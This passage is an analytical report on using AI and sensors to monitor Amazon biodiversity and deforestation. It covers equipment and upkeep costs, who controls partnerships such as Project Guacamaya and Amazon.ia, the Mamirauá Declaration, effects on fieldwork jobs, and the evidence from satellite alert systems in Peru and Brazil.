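If these multiples are odds ratios, as in the earlier paper, they overstate the differences in the share of people affected. The two surveys are also not independent, because the second includes the 2020 responses. Still, both suggest that the gap between rich and poor countries is at least as large for running costs as for purchase prices. The supplier problem helps to explain this. A British team could replace a broken sensor in a few days, but a team in a poorer country may have to import the replacement, clear it through customs and wait for a permit.

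Women made up 29% of the users and about 25% of the developers in the WILDLABS survey. Female users were 1.9 times as likely as male users to report a lack of technical skills, and 1.9 times as likely to report a lack of training. Among developers, women were 3.5 times as likely as men to lack access to testing sites and 2.5 times as likely to have trouble finding funding. WILDLABS did not publish separate results for women in developing economies, so it is unclear how much greater the disadvantage is for women who work there.

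The survey probably understates the gap between countries. Speaker and colleagues recruited respondents online, without random sampling, and only in English, so people with poor connections or little English were less likely to take part. In 2022, 57% of respondents still came from North America and Europe.

More recent evidence is similar but comes from very few people. Only 23 respondents to Lawson and Braunholtz's 2025 questionnaire answered the questions about equipment. Fourteen of them cited upfront cost as a barrier, 13 cited lack of access to the technology, and eight cited repair and maintenance. Half of the Indigenous respondents rated themselves as beginners, and none rated themselves as experts. Lawson and Braunholtz advise caution with such small groups.

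### Five years of a camera-trap network

Comini's case studies include enough prices to estimate the cost of a small network. The scheme in Rondônia uses 20 standard camera traps at about $400 each. In Acre, a basic kit for one community costs $3,000 to $15,000 and includes solar power, a smartphone, a GPS device, a drone and an internet connection. A field trip there costs $800 to $5,000, depending on the distance and the size of the team.

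The table applies these prices to a hypothetical network of 20 cameras. It assumes four trips a year to change batteries and memory cards, and that each camera will need replacing once in five years because humidity and heavy rain damage equipment in the Amazon.

| Cost over five years | Easy to reach | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cameras | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Community kit | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| **Purchase** | **$11,000** | **$23,000** |
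| 20 field trips | $16,000 | $100,000 |
| Replacement cameras | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| **Upkeep** | **$24,000** | **$108,000** |
| **Total** | **$35,000** | **$131,000** |

Upkeep is 69% of the total cost at the easily reached site and 82% at the remote one. The real share would be higher, since the table leaves out payments to monitors, internet subscriptions, and the time of a biologist who checks the pictures. A donor who supplied all the cameras, including the replacements, would cut the cost by 46% at the first site but only 12% at the second.

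The figures from Acre show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Monitoring 2.4 million hectares has estimated running costs of $200,000 to $300,000 a year, or $1–1.5 million over five years. Kits for 20 communities would cost between $60,000 and $300,000. Even with the most expensive kits and the lowest running costs, running costs would make up more than three-quarters of the five-year total. They come to only 8 to 13 US cents per hectare per year, so the monitoring may be good value but still cost more than the communities can pay.

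### Cheaper devices and connections

Because trips cost so much, a camera that needs fewer visits could be worth a higher price. An edge device runs the AI model inside the sensor and sends only the result. Sentinel, from the technology group Conservation X Labs, analyses camera-trap pictures on the spot. If a camera takes 3,000 one-megabyte pictures a month, sending them all would require three gigabytes. Sending a 50-byte line of text for each picture would require 150 kilobytes, which is 20,000 times less.

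A low-power radio network can carry messages that small. One type, LoRa, has a range of up to 15 kilometres in rural areas, according to Comini, though dense forest would probably shorten it. Devices using another type, NB-IoT, can run for up to ten years on a battery, but NB-IoT uses mobile operators' licensed frequencies, so it is of little use outside their coverage. Neither is suited to sending thousands of full-size photographs.

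The costing above gives a rough estimate of what such a device would be worth. Halving the number of trips would save $8,000 at the easily reached site and $50,000 at the remote one. The organisation would buy 40 cameras in five years, so it would break even if each camera cost $200 more at the first site or $1,250 more at the second. A radio receiver with its own power supply and internet link would take up part of the saving.

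Someone would still have to visit to clean lenses, replace damaged cameras and perhaps update the model. If a device had too little storage to keep its pictures, nobody could check them later, a drawback that Sutherland and colleagues raised about TinyML.

Satellite internet can reach remote communities. The Rondônia scheme has ten satellite hubs, and more than 20 communities in Acre have solar-powered connections. The larger Connect Forest People Network, funded by charities and companies, uses solar kits and low-orbit satellites to bring internet to 1,400 Indigenous communities in the Brazilian Amazon. The price of the Acre kit includes a connection, so getting online need not be expensive at first, but the costs of the subscription, batteries and repairs continue for as long as the community uses it.

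Open-source software has no licence fees. Kanindé's monitoring platform uses public satellite data and open-source tools, and cost roughly $40,000 to develop. Other groups could avoid much of that expense by adapting it, but they would still need analysts to check its alerts and somewhere to store the data. Access to donated commercial software is less certain to last. DroneDeploy gave the Rondônia scheme three years of access to its drone-mapping program. After that, someone has to pay for it, DroneDeploy has to renew the donation, or the scheme has to switch to another tool.

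Making equipment locally could make it cheaper to buy and repair. Peru's weather service, which pays over $30,000 for a monitoring station, is testing a low-cost one that it designed and partly 3D-printed. In Bolivia, a project assembles weather stations locally from open-source designs. Neither produces camera traps or sound recorders, but local technicians could learn to repair these too. Comini also recommends lower import tariffs on conservation equipment, which would help immediately and require no new technology.

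### When the grant ends

Most of these costs continue after a typical grant ends. CPI-Acre depends on short- and medium-term grants, which Comini says make it hard to keep trained people and expand successful projects. Equipment also takes longer to repair because there are few local workshops.

The Rondônia scheme shows how exposed a successful project can be when a donor leaves. It began in 2021 after two years of planning, and now covers 22 Indigenous territories and 6.4 million hectares. Its early funders included the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a German government programme, and USAID, the US foreign aid agency, which the US government closed in 2025. Comini describes finding continued funding as a "perpetual challenge", but does not report whether the closure reduced the monitoring.

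The scheme's running costs include payments to community monitors, regular training, data storage, and replacement equipment. If funding fell, cameras already in the forest would probably keep working for a while, but fewer people would collect the pictures or check alerts on the ground. Free software would still be available, which might make the project look more active than it was.

Small grants are not designed to cover these costs. WILDLABS received 523 applications for its annual awards, up from 251 the year before (WILDLABS, 2026). Of these, 302 involved AI and 97 were for projects planned in South America. The awards are worth $10,000 or $50,000. At the prices above, $10,000 would not quite buy the equipment for the easily reached network. The larger award would pay for that network for five years, but would keep the remote one running for little more than a year.

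A funder could instead buy fewer sensors and pay to keep them working. *Digital equity in a crowded tool space* urges funders to support local solutions and wider access to existing tools (Tabor, Stavros and colleagues, 2025). *When digital technologies stumble* argues that conservation groups should plan how to repair, remove or replace technology that fails (Urzedo, 2025). This could mean setting aside money at the start for repairs, moving the data and collecting dead sensors from the forest.

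### Energy and water for computing

Computing uses electricity, and many data centres also use water for cooling. Sorting photographs uses far less of both than running a large chatbot, so conservation is probably responsible for a very small part of AI's total use. Comini notes that data centres can be built outside the Amazon, which spares the forest but leaves other places to supply the power and water. Latin America's data centres are concentrated around São Paulo, Santiago in Chile, and Querétaro in central Mexico. Santiago and Querétaro have suffered long droughts, and residents there have protested about the water that data centres use. A conservation group that uses a foreign cloud service may be adding to demand on another continent.

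## Who owns, directs and works on the systems

A conservation group that uses a company's cloud service depends on that company, which sets the price of storage and can withdraw the service. Control over a monitoring system also includes control over its funding, its models and the publication of its results. Whoever has that control can decide whose questions the system is used to answer.

Funders influence what gets monitored. Yaguas National Park, in the Peruvian Amazon, needs rangers, boats and surveillance flights. McCarry, writing for the charity Conservation International, explains that the donors, governments and investors who might pay for them want proof that the forest is intact, its wildlife irreplaceable and its protection working. Monitoring designed to supply that proof will favour intact forest and remarkable animals. A nearby village might care more about whether its fish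 contain mercury, but donors may have no reason to fund that testing.

If an institute gives away its recordings instead of keeping them, it will have to ask for them back to run a better model on them in ten years. Developers choose the labels a model can use, which determine whether its maps can show fallow fields or sacred sites.

Cañas and colleagues note that earlier overviews of AI in conservation have guided research and even public policy, but were written from the perspective of the Global North. They wrote their own overview partly to add a Colombian perspective.

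### Helicopter research, foreign and domestic

In helicopter research, outsiders collect data in a country and analyse it at home without local partners. They gain publications and expertise, while the country may gain little more than a paper about its forest. AI can make even the visit unnecessary, because a foreign laboratory can download open recordings, train a model on them and publish it. A country that requires foreign collectors to work with a local partner may be unable to require the same of researchers who download the data.

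The same thing can happen within Latin America, which Cañas and colleagues call "internal colonialism". In a hypothetical example, a field assistant in Putumayo places the recorders, a technician at a provincial museum corrects the labels, and a team in Bogotá trains the model and lists only its own members as authors of the paper. Everyone involved is Colombian, so counting authors by nationality would not reveal the problem.

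Cañas and colleagues list the failure to properly credit people and organisations as one of the barriers to open data. A museum that expects no credit has little reason to share its recordings, which leaves fewer examples for training models of Neotropical species.

### Counting partnerships and grants

Research on cooperation between organisations gives some idea of who has influence. CGIAR, an international agricultural research partnership, describes a study that mapped 392 organisations and 793 cooperation ties in the Colombian and Peruvian Amazon from 2021 to 2023. Organisations had about four ties each on average, but the network relied on a few hubs and technology platforms and had weak links across the border. The study, *Institutional network relationships and environmental governance in the Colombian and Peruvian Amazon*, found limited integration of local organisations where environmental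 problems were most pressing. It covers environmental work in general, and a count of ties does not show who makes decisions.

The Bezos Earth Fund, Jeff Bezos's environmental charity, has announced $30 million in AI awards of up to $2 million each. The lead organisations include The Nature Conservancy and Yale University, both American, although the projects span five continents. A lead organisation usually manages the budget, so it has influence over the project even when it passes on much of the money.

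Foreign donors can also fund local groups directly. Lake (2026), in *Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature by 2030*, reports that Bezos's fund is giving the Amazon 15 grants worth more than $100 million in total, about three times the Humboldt Institute's 2024 budget. The largest share, $46 million, is for protecting forests and Indigenous lands, and its recipients include the Kayapó Indigenous Alliance and the Brazilian fund FUNBIO.

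### Project Guacamaya

Project Guacamaya, announced in Colombia in 2023, uses AI to analyse camera-trap pictures, sound recordings and satellite images of the Amazon. The Humboldt Institute and the Sinchi Institute, a public body that studies the Colombian Amazon, supply field data and knowledge of the species. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab develops the models with CinfonIA, an AI centre at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. Microsoft also provides cloud computing, and the American company Planet Labs supplies satellite images. Peru's environment ministry joined in March 2025.

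Fillippo Rangel's *Applications of AI for Sustainability* (2025), a master's thesis held by Tallinn University of Technology, describes how the partners work together. Rangel interviewed three people at Microsoft, two of whom also worked at CinfonIA, along with a former Humboldt researcher and a specialist in public-sector AI. He interviewed no one from Sinchi or from an Amazonian community, so his account mostly reflects the developers' view.

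The partners signed a memorandum of understanding. Each institution keeps control of its own data, and a new member can join only if all existing members agree. The partners set yearly priorities together and aim for consensus. The full memorandum is confidential, so outsiders cannot check its terms.

Sinchi negotiated some of these terms before joining. According to a Microsoft regional officer, Sinchi's director said at their first meeting that other multinationals had tried to take everything and left nothing for communities, institutions or scientists. The director became more receptive when Microsoft promised to open-source the models. Sinchi then set three conditions: it would accept no payment, the data would stay open, and the project would not exploit communities or their information. A public institute can evidently bargain with a large company that needs its data, though it may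 have less leverage once it relies on the company's software.

Another interviewee said that each institution decides whether to publish its training data, which is hard to reconcile with the open-data condition. If an institute keeps its pictures private, others can use and adapt the published model but cannot check what it was trained on.

A Microsoft officer says the company came up with the idea for Guacamaya when it was looking for projects that fitted its carbon and water targets. The other partners still have some influence over what the models do. Peru, for example, brought its own sound recordings and asked for a model to detect its national bird, the *gallito*.

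Communities take part only through the research institutes and have no direct contact with Microsoft or CinfonIA. This is partly because Colombian law requires prior consultation for formal dealings with Indigenous and local communities, a process the Microsoft officer sees as cumbersome. Residents install and move cameras. They also advised on Sparrow, a solar-powered field device with a camera, microphones and a satellite link, warning that the battery was too heavy to carry through the jungle and that lightning might strike an antenna hung too high.

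Fillippo Rangel calls this arrangement co-creation, and the developers did use residents' advice on equipment, but representatives of the partner institutions chose the year's priorities. Rangel also notes that the project may not formally record residents as participants or beneficiaries, which would make it hard for them to claim credit or a share of any gains.

The institutes received useful tools. One developer estimated that the camera-trap model had cut the time Sinchi spent sorting pictures by about 90%. The model's open-source software had over 35,000 downloads by 2025, although most were from Europe and the United States. The project had not yet published an evaluation of its effect on conservation.

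Guacamaya speeds up deforestation analysis, but Colombia's government could not officially use its maps because IDEAM, the national environmental information agency, does not formally recognise the project's results. When a new environment minister asked for the deforestation data, the project could not provide them through official channels. Microsoft's officer attributes IDEAM's position to distrust of AI and a preference for its own servers, which he says makes the agency's work much slower. The thesis does not include IDEAM's side, and an agency responsible for official figures could reasonably want to run the software itself.

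### Amazon.ia

Amazon.ia is a larger project at an earlier stage. Amazon.ia's *Actionable Biodiversity Intelligence for the Amazon*, a draft from May 2026, proposes permanent monitoring at 10 to 30 core sites, using sensors such as cameras and sound recorders, and occasional surveys at many more. AI models would combine these data with satellite images to track the condition of wildlife and forest across the Amazon.

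The organisers want to avoid the pattern of outsiders taking data from a site and analysing them elsewhere. Amazonian institutions would own the data systems, decide which models to develop and receive funds directly. National hubs, such as the Humboldt Institute, would train local teams and check the data. The organisers asked for $50 million over five years.

| Purpose | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
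| National hubs and site operations | 40% | $20 million |
| AI development and data science | 25% | $12.5 million |
| International technical partners | 20% | $10 million |
| Coordination, documentation and sharing knowledge | 15% | $7.5 million |

This budget leaves the local share uncertain. Amazonian institutions would receive about $20 million if they got only the money for hubs and sites, but $40 million if they also got all the money for AI development and coordination. Under the draft, local teams would build the models with support from Google Earth Engine, Microsoft and university laboratories, but the AI budget is not divided among these groups. Even if 30 core sites shared the entire $20 million, each would have only about $133,000 a year, with nothing left for the national hubs or the other sites.

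Local ownership would also depend on foreign services. The draft names nine international partners, eight American and one Spanish, that have committed technology or expertise. They would provide the cloud computing, so an institute that owned its recordings could still lose access to them if free hosting ended and it could not pay. Cañas and colleagues recommend that local bodies keep control of their repositories and that mirror copies be kept in tropical countries to guard against political upheaval. Such copies would reduce the risk of losing access, but someone would have to pay to maintain them.

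The headline of Cornwall's (2026) September article, *Inside the $100M AI bet to track wildlife across the vast Amazon*, gave a figure twice the $50 million requested in May. *Oplotą Amazonię siecią czujników, dronów i AI. Miliony na rozwój projektu* (Geekweek Interia, 2026), a Polish news report from November, explains that researchers think the network needs about $100 million to reach its full potential. It also says the Bezos Earth Fund has provided $14 million, which is 28% of the May request and 14% of the later estimate. The fund's own $100 million package for the Amazon is a separate figure that covers all 15 grants.

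Amazon.ia has begun trials at Mamirauá in Brazil and Los Amigos in Peru. In late November, Newsroom America's *George Mason Scientist Joins International Push to Monitor Amazon Biodiversity* (2026) reported that more than 50 researchers and partner organisations were still working to establish the network. The draft's most striking example is imaginary. In it, a park manager receives an alert about declining mammals and discovers an illegal hunting camp. Local ownership is also still a plan, and the first test will be whether the money reaches the hubs and sites directly.

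### The OpenAI to Z Challenge

In 2025, OpenAI ran a contest to find possible archaeological sites in the Amazon. Like AI projects in conservation, the contest raised questions about who benefits from data on the region. Entrants used OpenAI's models to search satellite images, laser scans of the ground, old maps and written records, including Indigenous oral histories. They competed on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, for $400,000 in prizes. The first prize was $250,000, partly in cash and partly in credit for OpenAI's services.

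OpenAI presented its Amazonian archaeology challenge as a way to "push the limits" of AI through global cooperation on knowledge. Regattieri (2025) argues in *Unpacking OpenAI's Amazonian Archaeology Initiative* that it was really product development by volunteers. Finding faint traces of settlement under trees tests how well a model handles sparse and ambiguous data, a skill also valuable in mining, industrial agriculture and logistics. Entrants provided examples and methods, mostly without pay, and gave up their rights to them under a CC0 licence, which lets anyone use the work for any purpose.

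In Brazil, any project to locate or interpret archaeological remains needs approval from IPHAN, the national heritage institute. The Society of Brazilian Archaeology complained to the heritage authorities and the Ministry of Indigenous Peoples that the contest bypassed this process and treated archaeology as a data-science task, separate from fieldwork and consent.

The objection about procedure is stronger than the one about motive. Regattieri infers OpenAI's aims from the design of the contest and the commercial value of the skills it tested. This evidence shows that the company could benefit, but not that this was its main purpose. The licence also benefits Brazil, whose universities can use the entries for free. But once someone has published the location of a possible site, neither IPHAN nor the people living there can make it secret again.

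### Who can leave

The three projects divide control in different ways.

| | Project Guacamaya | Amazon.ia, as planned | OpenAI to Z Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The institutes hold field data, and Planet Labs holds satellite images | Amazonian sites and national hubs, using foreign cloud services | The sources were already public, and anyone may use the entries |
| Who trains the models | CinfonIA and Microsoft | Local teams with foreign companies and universities | OpenAI, while entrants apply the models |
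| Who pays | Mainly Microsoft, while the institutes contribute staff and fieldwork | Donors, including the Bezos Earth Fund | OpenAI pays the prizes, and entrants give their time |
| Who can leave | Probably any partner, but the institutes would lose computing and engineers | Donors and technology partners, while sites would keep their data | OpenAI, once it has awarded the prizes, but not the people living near a reported site |

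Microsoft and Sinchi could probably both leave Guacamaya, because a memorandum of understanding is not usually binding, but this freedom is more useful to Microsoft, which depends less on the partnership. Microsoft would lose one environmental project among many. Sinchi would keep its pictures and the open-source software but would have to find other engineers and computers.

Guacamaya gets its satellite images through a global agreement between Microsoft and Planet Labs. Norway pays Planet Labs to give several countries, including Colombia, free access to images for environmental monitoring, so the institutes might have another source, though only for as long as Norway paid.

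### The Mamirauá Declaration

An attempt to set common rules for such partnerships began in September 2025 at a meeting in Tefé, in the Brazilian Amazon. *Transforming Biodiversity Monitoring in the Amazon*, from the German AI research centre DFKI, describes the participants as scientists, conservation practitioners, technologists and philanthropic organisations. They drafted the Mamirauá Declaration, which the organisers launched that November at COP30, the UN climate summit in Belém.

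The Mamirauá Institute's *Mamirauá Declaration on Biodiversity Monitoring in Amazonia* commits signatories to work towards compatible monitoring methods, shared governance, training and long-term funding. They agree to follow the CARE principles for Indigenous data and to obtain free, prior and informed consent for work that affects Indigenous territories. They are supposed to set up regional coordination, agree on methods and secure funding in the first two years, then bring the declaration's principles into national strategies and laws between the third and fifth years. Linking national data systems is a longer-term goal.

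None of this is enforceable under the declaration. Signatories commit only "within their scope of action", and the text contains no budget, penalties or complaints procedure. It provides for an oversight body, to be created later, that would include governments and Indigenous Peoples. An Indigenous organisation could publicly accuse a signatory of breaking its promise on consent, but could not use the declaration to stop the project or claim compensation.

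Governments would have to make the legal changes, and it is unclear how many have signed. XPRIZE's *Historic Mamirauá Declaration Announced at COP30* reports 30 signatories and names 14. The 14 include two Brazilian federal research institutes but no ministry or Indigenous organisation, although the other 16 may include some. Only four of the 14 are based in the Amazon, all in Brazil.

### Labelling, fieldwork and jobs

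Training data come from people with different skills and rewards. Specialists marked the bird calls in PteroSet, the Colombian sound dataset, while volunteers label wildlife on iNaturalist. Cañas and colleagues describe how observations on such platforms improve the model, which then attracts more contributors. Volunteers get a useful tool in return, but the exchange works best for those with a phone and spare time.

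Contests pay only a few of their contributors. If 500 people had each spent 40 hours on the OpenAI to Z Challenge, the prizes would have averaged $20 an hour. But the first prize alone was more than 60% of the total, so most entrants would have earned nothing.

Pay for routine fieldwork is easy to overlook in partnership agreements. Amazon.ia's draft includes a budget for training and local teams but does not specify wages or a number of jobs. The Mamirauá Declaration contains no commitment on pay. A project could therefore satisfy both while relying on volunteers to place sensors and label recordings.

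The Guacamaya interviews offer some evidence on whether AI replaces conservation workers, but they measure time rather than jobs. If the model cuts sorting time by 90%, a researcher who spent 100 days a year sorting pictures would need only 10, but ten times as many pictures would take 100 days again. The sound tool let researchers skip about 80% of 600 hours of recordings, leaving about 120 hours to review, so five times as many recordings would fill the original time. Cheap sensors make it possible to collect this much more data, but only if the institute can pay for more fieldwork.

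Microsoft's officer says the time saved lets biologists ask harder questions, such as why a species calls more in one place than another. This is plausible at Sinchi or Humboldt, where permanent staff have other research to do, but a temporary assistant hired only to sort pictures might lose their contract.

Taxonomists, who describe and classify species, are harder to replace. Cañas and colleagues say taxonomy and traditional fieldwork remain essential because so much tropical diversity is still unexplored. Experts also need to check and correct the models' results.

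Automation could nevertheless reduce the number of future experts. Amazon.ia says the cost of DNA barcoding, which identifies a specimen from a short piece of its DNA, has fallen from $30 to less than a cent. Funders may therefore see little reason to pay for identification by eye, even though barcoding depends on reference specimens that experts have named. Trainees also learn by sorting common animals, and if software takes over that work, fewer people may gain the experience needed to identify difficult specimens. The South African panel also raised this risk.

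These systems could increase or reduce paid work for field assistants. More sensors create installation and repair work, and the monitoring scheme in Rondônia pays community monitors. But devices that send their results by radio need fewer visits, so less money goes to local guides and boat crews.

### The case for and against outside partners

Foreign and corporate partners can provide resources that many institutes cannot afford. The former Humboldt researcher told Fillippo Rangel that the institute lacks the computing resources to develop models itself, so it seeks alliances with companies and universities. Guacamaya can map deforestation across the whole Amazon in about six hours, according to Microsoft's officer. Sinchi's biologists might still be sorting every picture by hand if Sinchi had waited until it could build its own system.

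An outside company or foundation with a long-term commitment can also keep a project going when ministers change. Microsoft's officer said that Colombia had replaced 53 ministers in just over two years, which made it hard for officials to follow through on a project. Outsiders can also connect institutes in different countries, which could help in a region where cross-border cooperation is weak. Open-source models let other groups benefit without joining the partnership, and reliable monitoring may help parks attract money for rangers.

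An institute that depends on a company or donor can lose that support when the company's strategy changes or the donor moves on to another cause. If one company supplied its money, computing and engineers, the institute has to replace all three at once. While the partnership lasts, the institute may also avoid asking for work that its partner would dislike, such as a study of damage caused by the partner's customers or suppliers.

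Dependence can also keep local staff from developing skills. If foreign engineers always fix the model, local staff learn to use it but not to change it, and the next project needs foreign engineers too. Cañas and colleagues warn that using global models without local evaluation can create technological dependence and lead to wrong conclusions about Neotropical species. An outside system may fail to influence public policy if the responsible agency does not trust it or cannot run it.

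The benefits are easier to document so far, because time savings appear within months, while the harm from dependence may become visible only when a partner leaves. An institute can limit that harm by asking for copies of its data in a standard format, training for its engineers, and enough notice to switch services. It has the best chance of getting these terms before it hands over its data, as Sinchi's negotiation with Microsoft suggests.

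Amazonian countries also have their own expertise. The Federal University of Amazonas' *AI Research in the Amazon* describes a group in Manaus developing models to monitor biodiversity from sound and images. *Collaborative research networks as a strategy to synthesize knowledge of Amazonian biodiversity* describes SynBiAm, a network of 47 institutions from Brazil and abroad. Foreign members can contribute to such a network without owning its data or setting its priorities.

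A public institute could provide some of the computing and engineering that companies now supply. According to Revista Amazônia's *Instituto de inteligência artificial para o clima, com sede em Brasília* (2026), Brazil, UNESCO and the UN telecommunications agency planned to launch a Brasília-based AI institute for climate at COP31 in November 2026. Its first project would target deforestation in the Amazon. Such an institute would be less affected by changes in a company's strategy but more affected by cuts in government budgets.

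## Forest alerts: who receives them and who is punished

Brazil's national space research institute, INPE, has mapped forest loss in the Amazon by satellite since 1988, mostly without AI. Inspectors use its images to find illegal clearing, and banks and exporters use them to check farms. In Peru, a charity sent alerts to Indigenous communities and paid residents to investigate them. An alert can bring a household a wage, help against invaders, or the loss of its bank loan, depending on who receives it.

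### From satellite image to alert

Each pixel in a satellite image records the light from one patch of ground. When INPE launched DETER, its rapid-alert system, in 2004, it used images with pixels 250 metres across, each covering 6.25 hectares. Pixels from the Landsat satellites are 30 metres across and cover 0.09 hectares, but the coarser images covered the whole Brazilian Amazon every day.

An analyst or a program finds clearings by comparing a new image with earlier ones of the same place and looking for changes in colour, texture and shape. The system then ignores any patch below a minimum area. For PRODES, INPE's annual map, the minimum in the Amazon is 6.25 hectares. *O uso dos dados do Prodes para avaliar a conformidade ambiental* (Almeida, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) traces this minimum to the paper maps of the 1980s, on which the smallest patch staff could draw was one square millimetre.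 INPE has kept it so that new figures remain comparable with old ones.

Clouds delay alerts, especially between November and April, because ordinary satellite cameras can't photograph the ground through them. By the time the sky clears, the people who cut down the trees may have left. Radar works through cloud, but its images are harder to interpret.

| System | Images | Smallest clearing reported | How it finds clearings |
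|---|---|---|---|
| PRODES, annual map of Brazil | Landsat until 2023, then Sentinel satellites | 6.25 ha in the main Amazon map | Analysts inspect images, and INPE is adding AI |
| DETER, rapid alerts in Brazil | Optical | 25 ha at first, 3 ha after 2015 | Analysts inspect images |
| Deter-R, Brazil, 2021–2024 | Radar | 1 ha, later 0.4 ha | Thresholds |
| TropiSCO, tropical forests | Radar | 0.1 ha | Thresholds |
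| GLAD, the Landsat alerts used in Peru | Landsat | 0.09 ha (one pixel) | Decision trees |

Of these, only GLAD, from the University of Maryland, has long used machine learning, in the simple form of decision trees. *Configuration Assessment of Deter-RT* (Reis, Doblas and colleagues, 2025) reports that every DETER system in operation in August 2025 depended on people inspecting images. The research on DETER is therefore evidence about satellites and inspectors, and should not count as a success for AI. The radar systems are automatic, but they flag a clearing when the signal changes by more than a set amount. Another radar system, RADD, uses Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of forest loss as each new image arrives.

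INPE closed Deter-R because it depended on Google Earth Engine. Even a national space agency can lose a system built on a foreign company's platform. INPE and French partners are developing a replacement, Deter-RT. In tests, stricter settings reduced false alarms but missed more clearings. An agency with few inspectors might prefer the strict settings, while a community facing small invasions might accept more false alarms to catch them early. INPE plans to check the new alerts against optical images before sending them to government agencies.

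### The Peruvian trial

WRI, an environmental research organisation, notes in its Peru case study, *Use of Near-Real-Time Deforestation Alerts*, that little research exists on how people use alerts to make decisions on the ground. The best evidence on communities comes from *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021), which reports a randomised trial in 76 Indigenous communities near the Napo and Amazon rivers in Loreto, northern Peru. The average community had 486 people and about 6,500 hectares of land, a large area to patrol without knowing where to look.

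Leaders of Indigenous federations chose the 76 from 122 eligible communities, considering local interest, logistics and safety. The organisers then drew lots in front of the leaders to assign 39 communities to the programme and 37 to a control group. Each participating community chose three monitors, and Rainforest Foundation US, the charity that designed the programme, arranged their training in a smartphone mapping app. The monitors received monthly alerts from Geobosques, Peru's national monitoring platform, and earned money for a monthly patrol, regardless of how much clearing they reported or how much forest survived. The community then decided whether to act itself or call the authorities.

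Three of the 39 communities never took part. One was heavily invested in timber and had no interest. Staff could not safely reach the other two because of illegal activity nearby. Slough and colleagues still counted all three in the programme group, because leaving out difficult cases could have made the programme look more effective than it was.

| Group and period | Estimated change in forest loss per community | 95% confidence interval | One-sided p-value |
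|---|---|---|---|
| All communities, first year | −8.4 ha | −19.4 to +2.6 ha | 0.06 |
| All communities, second year | −3.3 ha | −13.6 to +7.0 ha | 0.26 |
| More threatened half, first year | −22.0 ha | −46.3 to +2.3 ha | 0.04 |

The headline figure of 21% for the second year does not appear in the paper's main text, but it is consistent with the paper's other results. The first-year fall of 8.4 hectares was 52% of the control group's average loss, so control communities lost about 16 hectares each that year. The paper puts the fall over both years at 37%, which implies a two-year loss of about 32 hectares per control community. That leaves roughly 16 hectares for the second year, and the second-year fall of 3.3 hectares is 21% of that.

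These percentages make the results sound more certain than they are. Neither year's fall was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though Slough and colleagues used a one-sided test for a fall, which makes a fall easier to detect than a two-sided test would. The first-year interval ranges from a fall in forest loss larger than the control group's entire loss to a small increase. The original plan covered only the first year, and the second was an extension.

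The effect may have shrunk in the second year because clearing fell in the control group. Slough and colleagues found signs that a government campaign against coca growing had reduced clearing in the most threatened control communities. They found no evidence that the programme pushed clearing elsewhere, but that estimate was also imprecise.

The Peruvian trial was one of six coordinated experiments on community monitoring of shared natural resources. The average effect across all six was smaller than Peru's, but there was strong evidence that it was not zero (p < 0.005). This makes it more likely that the programme in Peru worked. Because the six experiments had community monitoring in common, the pooled result is better evidence for paying and training local monitors than for using satellites.

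### What the alerts contributed

The Peruvian trial tested alerts, training and pay together, so it cannot show how much forest the technology saved. Paid patrols might have worked almost as well with paper maps, or the alerts might have been essential because they showed monitors where to go.

Monitors became better at finding clearings. The number of reports they submitted each month doubled over the first year, although they did not walk further or patrol more often. Slough and colleagues suggest that the monitors learned where clearing was likely, but the researchers could not tell whether this knowledge came from the alerts or from patrolling.

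A trial could separate the effect of alerts from that of paid patrols by giving some communities alerts alone, some paid patrols alone, some both and some neither. With 76 communities, each group would have only 19. Comparing two of these groups would widen the margin of error from about 11 hectares to about 16, as large as the control group's yearly forest loss. A useful trial would therefore need several times as many communities.

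The alerts were free, and the main expenses were smartphones and payments to monitors. If the patrols produced most of the benefit, a donor who supplied only the alerts would save money but lose most of that benefit.

### Gains and losses inside the community

The monitors gained income and authority. In a survey a year into the programme, 91% of residents could name at least one monitor. The share who saw monitors as responsible for the forest was 22.5 percentage points higher than in control communities, and fewer residents saw traditional leaders as responsible. This change could be an improvement for communities with no agreed forest authority, but it also shifted influence towards the three people who were given phones and paid a wage.

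Other residents of programme communities became less willing to contribute. They offered less compensation for patrols and relied less on assemblies or group patrols for information. Slough and colleagues interpret this as paid staff taking over a job that volunteers had often neglected. In that case, ending the grant could leave the forest less protected than it was before the programme, because residents might not resume the work.

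Outsiders did most of the clearing, often through private deals that a resident or family made without the rest of the community knowing. Monitoring could therefore protect the community's shared forest while costing some neighbours a source of income. It could also endanger monitors who came across people clearing the forest illegally. The trial did not measure how the lost income and the danger were shared between richer and poorer households.

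### Alerts without and with a state behind them

Publishing alerts does not seem to be enough to reduce forest loss. *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics* (Moffette, Alix-Garcia and Shea, 2021) examines what happened after GLAD alerts became freely available. An earlier version, *Near Real-Time Forest Monitoring Can Decrease Deforestation*, describes the sample as randomly chosen square kilometres of forest in 22 tropical countries.

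The availability of forest alerts alone had no detectable effect, according to a summary from the University of Maryland. In Africa, however, forests in areas where someone had subscribed to alerts were 18% less likely to lose trees than the 2011–2016 average, equivalent to avoiding about 495 square kilometres of clearing each year. The study found no robust effect in South America or Asia. Subscriptions weren't randomly assigned, so other changes, such as a park hiring more rangers at the same time, may have contributed to the result in Africa.

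DETER had stronger enforcement behind it because its alerts went to Ibama, Brazil's federal environmental enforcement agency. Ibama's officers can fine offenders, seize or destroy their equipment, and embargo the land. Speed matters because officers who arrive after the clearing is finished may find no equipment left to seize.

Measuring DETER's effect is difficult because inspectors go where clearing is worst, so places with many fines often have heavy deforestation even if the fines work. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019) uses cloud cover to get around this problem. When cloud hid a municipality from DETER, it generated fewer alerts and received fewer fines, for reasons unrelated to how much its landowners wanted to clear. The paper uses this variation to estimate how fines in one year affected clearing in the next, in 521 municipalities from 2006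 to 2016.

The economists estimated that halving monitoring and enforcement would increase deforestation by 44%. They assumed that clouds affect clearing only through enforcement. Rain could break that assumption by making forest harder to burn, so they controlled for rainfall and temperature. They also controlled for areas that clouds hid from PRODES, which they used to measure clearing. The published version, *DETER-ing Deforestation* (2023), also concludes that enforcement reduced deforestation.

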